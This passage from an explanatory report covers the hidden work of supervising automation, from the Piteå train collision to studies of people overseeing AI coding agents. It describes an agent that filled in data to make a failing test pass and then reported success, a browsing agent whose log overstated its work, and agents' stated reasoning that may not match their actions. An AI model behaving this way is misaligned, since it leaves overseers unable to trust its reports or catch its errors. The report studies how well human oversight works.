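The control centre in Boden, in northern Sweden, also adopted STEG, but controllers there did not trust one of its main functions, which carried out the plan automatically, and many did not use it. Eva Lotta Hogberg of the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority reports in *Risk management of Operators Interpretation of Information from New Technology* (2022) that these controllers had to change the plan in STEG and then enter the corresponding commands by hand in Argus, a separate traffic control system. An intervention that should have taken one edit took two, and the plan and the commands could disagree.

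On 21 September 2016, freight train 9207 was heading for Piteå on a single track. It was running early, so the controller planned to let it reach Piteå before freight train 6032 left in the opposite direction. Then 9207 developed a technical fault and lost time. The driver reported the fault, but the controller did not revise the plan.

When the driver of train 6032 asked to leave Piteå, Argus showed a train still on the line. The controller concluded that train 9207 had arrived and that the detection equipment was faulty, as it sometimes was. He seems to have had two reasons. A paper form listed two drivers who had arrived, and he took one of them for the driver of 9207, though both had come on earlier trains. STEG also appeared to show that 9207 had reached Piteå, because he had changed its entry himself while working on the plan.

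He let train 6032 pass the red signal. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Summary and safety recommendations* (2017) states that both drivers braked when they saw each other's headlights. 6032 had stopped by the time the trains collided, but train 9207 was still travelling at about 50 kilometres an hour. Nobody was seriously injured.

STEG showed the plan and the record of what had happened on the same graph, separated by a moving line that marked the present. Controllers could change entries on both sides of the line, and STEG did not check whether a change was plausible. A controller could move a train into the past without being warned that this contradicted the data from Argus. This easy editing gave controllers the new task of making sure that the graph still matched the railway.

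According to the logs, the controller had also scrolled far ahead in the hour before the accident to plan later traffic, which left less of the screen for current traffic. His training had encouraged him to plan ahead. Hogberg suggests that this may have made him monitor less closely. The researchers behind STEG had stressed that planning ahead worked best with automatic execution, but he was working without it.

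STEG was only one of several causes. The controller gave more weight to the paper form than to either computer system, and most of the tracks at Piteå had no detection equipment that could have shown him where 9207 was. The same kind of error would have been possible with a paper graph. The case still shows the risk of judging a design by its first site. In Norrköping, controllers who had helped to develop STEG learned it quickly, but the developers did not analyse how much this depended on the controllers' years of work with paper graphs. The controller in Boden had little experience, and Hogberg notes that an experienced controller might read more from a line on a screen than a new controller would.

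In its risk analysis before introducing STEG in Boden, the railway noted the stress of switching between planning and carrying out the plan, but rated it harmless and treated it as a matter of service quality. Boden's staff also had other unmet needs. After discussions with them, Törnquist Krasemann (2017) recommended software that would trim and correct the plan before controllers received it, and a function that would assess the plan's likely consequences as the day went on.

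### When easier intervention stops helping

A display that explains a plan saves work only if reading it takes less time than finding the answer some other way. Suppose the van planner makes 200 changes a day and attaches to each an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read. A dispatcher who reads them all spends about 67 minutes a day. Before, she looked up the reasons only for the 40 changes she questioned, at a minute each, so the explanations add about 27 minutes to her day.

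If she opens the explanations only for the 40 changes she questions, she spends about 13 minutes and saves 27. But then they cannot help her notice a bad change that looks normal. Alerts are the usual remedy, but Klein and colleagues warned that alerts with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late.

*Coactive Design* cautions that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should aim for enough observability rather than the maximum. *The GMOC Model* seems to recommend the opposite, since it argues for showing the whole complexity of a process. The two recommendations are compatible if the information is presented in a form the operator has learned to read. A train graph contains a great deal of information, but a trained controller can see a conflict in it at a glance. The same information in a list would take much longer to read, and a new controller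 may not find the graph much easier than the list. Even a good display takes some work to use. In the hose runs, the robot's operator changed the angle of the main view an average of 34 times per run.

Finer control has a similar drawback. A dispatcher who can only accept or reject a plan has one decision to make. If she can also change the van, the order, the deadline and the priorities, she has to work out which change would do the least damage, and she may keep adjusting a route that was already good enough. Fildes and colleagues' study of sales forecasts suggests that such small adjustments often do harm. Better software will not necessarily solve the problem. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs skills for working with people.

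Some processes are too fast for any of these designs. The humanoid robot's operator received its data at least half a second late, so he could do little to stop it from falling. The team saw this early on from the table and put much of its effort into the walking software instead of giving the operator controls that he could not use in time. Bainbridge's remedy of automatic shutdown suits fast processes that can stop safely, but a robot cannot stop safely in mid-stride, so it needs software that restores its balance. The operator can still help by choosing an easier path before the robot starts to walk.

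An override can also be too easy. At Piteå, the automatic protection worked as intended and kept the signal at red because there was a train on the line. To send 6032 past it, the controller had to establish which train had last used the line, where that train was now, and whether the signals at the far end were locked. These checks were required on purpose, and a button that skipped them would have made the railway more dangerous. The controller needed a reliable answer about where 9207 was. STEG could have given him a more reliable one if it had blocked changes to events it had already recorded, although the graph would have been slightly harder to edit.

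## Do people who supervise AI agents face the same hidden work?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out a task in many steps. It chooses each step as it goes, and can search the web, edit files or run commands. Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from coding agents, which write and change software. People who use coding agents do much the same hidden work as dispatchers and signallers, especially finding out what the machine has done, but they do most of it after the agent has finished.

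### How an agent makes and changes a plan

Suppose the delivery firm wants a field for closing times in its route planner, and a developer asks a coding agent to add one. The software around the language model sends the model the request and a list of tools it can use. The model writes a reply that may contain a plan in ordinary sentences and an instruction to use a tool, for example to open a file. The software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

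This is a planning loop, but the plan is only text. A route planner recalculates its plan from fixed rules, whereas an agent can depart from its plan at any step because each step depends on all the text so far, including error messages.

In this invented case, the agent plans to add the closing-time field to the database, show it on the screen, make the route planner apply it and run the tests. A test fails because 9,000 existing customers have no closing time. The agent enters 5 p.m. for all of them, the test passes, and the agent reports that it has completed the plan. The report is accurate, but the route planner will no longer send a van to any of those customers in the evening.

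The developer can correct this by typing "leave the closing time blank for existing customers". She can also ask the agent why it chose 5 p.m., and it will answer in plain language. Older planners were harder to correct. British signallers, for example, had to wait for an outside company to change the weights in automatic route setting (ARS).

The answer may be wrong, however. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. ARS's replies to signallers went out of date quickly, but each one described a comparison the software had actually made. An agent's explanation is newly written text, so the developer may have to check it against the code.

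### Where a user can step in

The developer has several ways to intervene, and each leaves her with something else to do.

| Way of stepping in | What the developer does | What she still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the plan | Reads the four steps before work starts | Notice what the plan leaves out |
| Approve single actions | Allows or refuses each command | Work out how each command affects the rest |
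| Interrupt | Stops the agent partway through | Find out which changes are half finished |
| Redirect | Types a new instruction | Check that the agent followed it and changed nothing else |
| Undo | Restores an earlier version of the code | Deal with effects outside the code, such as missed deliveries |

Approving the plan would not have caught the 5 p.m. entry, because the agent had not yet encountered the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out more generally that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. It adds that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying the user rather than giving them control.

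Approving every action gives the user more chances to catch a mistake but interrupts them constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as the default in March 2026 for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked before every file change and command. Amazon's system for building agents is more flexible, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It offers both simple confirmation and "return of control", in which a person can change an action's details or add information before the agent continues.

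An agent's actions are easiest to undo if it has avoided permanent changes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that the user can reverse. This reduces the work of repairing a mistake, but the user still has to notice it.

### Developers who rely on the plan

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervised coding agents. The interviews took place by video in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All 17 developers used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss their work.

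Many of the developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One looked only at the plan and the result, and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, since a plan may be a few lines long and the code hundreds. The researchers interviewed the developers but did not watch them work or compare plans with code, so they could not tell how often this shortcut lets a mistake through.

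The developers did a lot of work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, revised plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones that were easier to check. They found it hard to judge how much detail to give. One felt silly telling an agent to use Python when that seemed obvious, but agents also went wrong when developers left such things out. Another found that over a long project an agent would forget an important technical decision and make a different one hours later. Keeping a decision in force can take work here too, although agents do not overwrite an edit every 300 seconds as the van planner did.

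Two developers described redirecting an agent in the middle of a job as inefficient or unreliable, and one of them usually stopped the agent, rewrote the request and started again. Starting again takes less effort than it did for Finegold's circuit engineer because the agent redoes the work, but the developer still has to review the new version.

Review work also increases when an agent fixes its own mistakes. Some developers felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. If the code takes 20 minutes to read and needs three corrections, a developer who reads it in full four times spends 80 minutes reading, although typing the corrections might take only one or two minutes.

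One developer who wanted to make a small edit by hand, such as changing a font size, first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code because an agent had written it. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 also worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, which suggests they did not want to approve every step.

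The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers gave it small jobs that it finished quickly. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so watching them may matter more than it did at the time of these interviews.

### How often users approve, interrupt and correct

Records of real sessions support the developers' account. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. A turn is one message from the user and the work that follows it. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In 45.7 per cent, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users therefore objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was running.

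Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that a system people have to correct routinely needs reconfiguring or replacing. Users do routinely correct coding agents, but Herrmann's standard may not suit these agents, because some of the pushback is ordinary collaboration, in which a person sees a first version and realises what they want. Users also discarded a lot of the agents' code, with about 59 per cent of it ending up in the version they saved.

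The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and most used Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues also relied on language models to identify pushback, after checking them against human judgements. The figures may differ for company software, where mistakes can be more serious.

Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. The higher rate need not mean they were more vigilant, because a user who has turned approvals off can't stop the agent by refusing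 an action and has to interrupt it instead.

People also supervise plans more actively than details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but 20 per cent of those about how to do it. On average, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all of that output at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes per message, and a typical session had about four messages.

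Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out an action. The low rejection rate for actions doesn't prove that users were careless, because nearly all the actions may have been safe. A researcher would have to know which actions were dangerous to tell whether users were careless.

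Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more permission requests.

Refusing a request takes no more effort than approving it, so the effort of responding cannot explain this result. The effort lies in reading the request. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, 50 requests take almost 17 minutes, nearly all of it spent on safe commands. But the testers may also have trusted the agent or failed to understand the command, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. They also had less to lose in a test environment than a developer whose own files were at risk. Some of the fall during a session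 could have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the later requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify a new default, in which an automated check approves or blocks most actions. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, but the gap between 89 and 13.6 per cent is too large to dismiss for that reason.

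The new default relieves users of the tedious task of approving actions, but they may have to resume it if the agent gets stuck. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who may have been away for hours, then has to take over approvals at a difficult moment, the position Bainbridge described in 1983. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

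### When users edit the plan

Usage data cannot show whether stepping in improved the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that did everyday tasks in a simulation. The study assigned each person to one of four conditions: the agent worked alone, or the person could edit its plan, check and change its actions, or do both.

The table shows how often the agent finished with a correct result in three of the six tasks, and on average across all six.

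| Task | Weakness in the agent's own work | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person checks actions | Person does both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | The plan put two transactions in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | The plan was correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was correct, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
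| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Stepping in helped when people did it at the point where the agent had gone wrong. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, and checking the actions helped with the trip. But people also damaged good plans, as with the alarms. On average, plans were slightly worse when people could edit them, and results did not differ significantly overall.

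Editing took effort, but 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. They had difficulty judging which plans needed changing. For the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3 and 27 per cent of people in each condition either trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. Involving people in planning and execution didn't make their trust more accurate, and it increased their mental load.

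The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so the success rates are out of date. The damage to good plans may come partly from an unusual format that required exactly one action in each main step. The finding about judgement is more likely to hold for newer agents, because a better agent's mistakes should be rarer and may look more plausible.

If the difficulty is judging the agent's work, a clearer account of that work might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. The agent displayed its plan, each action and screenshots of the pages it visited, and people could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result.

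In one attempt, the agent was supposed to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart, but the order also included garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two in the cart. The participant could have corrected the order within seconds of noticing the discrepancy.

The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a final study, 12 people found errors faster with the display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that time saved is not enough to judge a display by.

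Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went further than they should have. One group first set four rules about what the agent could do. Among the first 94 eligible participants, the share of overreach this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower than in a group that relied on approving actions as they came up. The estimate is rough because only 16 of the 94 had written rules, and the true difference could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points.

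The rule writers were also more lenient with the actions that did reach them for approval. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching ones, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. A dispatcher's rule that no van may enter the harbour after three is easier to get right, because she knows exactly what she wants to prevent.

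### Does supervision wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can read, so the person gets into the habit of approving its actions. The person also loses the skill and awareness needed to catch mistakes, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

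Their position paper, published in August 2026, reports no new experiment. It relies on older research on automation, developers' accounts of their own fatigue, and early studies of AI use. One of those early studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they were not supervising an agent. The paper also cites the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi is an author of both, so they are not fully independent.

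The argument combines effects that work at different speeds. Tiredness can set in within an hour and pass after a break, whereas loss of skill takes much longer and requires practice to reverse. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which could be tiredness or habit but not loss of skill. The out-of-the-loop experiments also mostly tested people for short periods. The evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people stop reading requests.

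Expertise seems to help people recover when an agent gets into difficulty. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, those that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time when the user appeared to be an expert in the task, and 4 per cent when the user appeared to be a novice. If supervising agents erodes expertise, it could also make recovery less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge documents, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that people have to be alert to use an explanation well. The experiment with the new display supports this point.

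Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest give the supervisor more to do. For example, people could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or regularly do the job without AI. Firms could rotate staff and schedule breaks. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether anyone catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that firms could use the results to judge staff.

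### Is the person in a loop at all?

People often describe all these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase comes from control engineering and misdescribes most systems that make decisions. In a control loop such as cruise control, the effect of each action feeds back to the controller, and a person can be part of that circuit. But when software recommends refusing a loan and a clerk approves the refusal, the outcome does not normally feed back to the sources of the information. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a person mainly to make such a system sound safe.

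The label can also have legal consequences. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a firm that adds a clerk with little real influence may be able to argue that those rights do not apply.

The objection is less persuasive for coding agents, which act, receive a result and act again. Their users see at least some of the results and can respond. But a loop does not necessarily give the person a useful role in it. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. Asking these questions would expose the weakness of a permission request that almost everyone approves, whatever we call the arrangement.

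A review of more than 100 studies found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creative tasks. A developer with a coding agent does both kinds of work, so the pair might write better software than either would alone, even if the developer is poor at approving commands.

Military planners face a harder version of the problem, because they have to decide whether a system is ready before anyone depends on it. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence such testing can justify in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They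 reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

For instance, testers usually assume that the system they tested is the one people will use, but an agent that stores memories changes from week to week without anyone updating it. An operator who learned its behavior in training may therefore have an outdated idea of what it will do. Richard and colleagues also warn that agents can give operators more to supervise and less time to intervene, and that nobody should assume there is human oversight merely because an operator is present.

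The review did not assess whether people can supervise these agents effectively. That would require experiments with operators, which were outside its scope, and a stable measure of the agent's performance. Without such a measure, testers cannot tell whether an operator relies on the agent too much or too little.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit and education. An agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, but a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes software.

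Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These measures have to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

The article addresses part of the hidden work, because it covers understanding the system as well as stopping it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and calls for suitable interface tools. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

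But Article 14 sets no limit on how much effort an intervention may take, and does not require anyone to measure it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether they realistically can. A hiring system could have a clearly marked override button, but if a recruiter needed an hour of investigation to know whether to press it and had only five minutes for each applicant, the button would be of little use.

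The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a firm needs to check which date now applies to its system.
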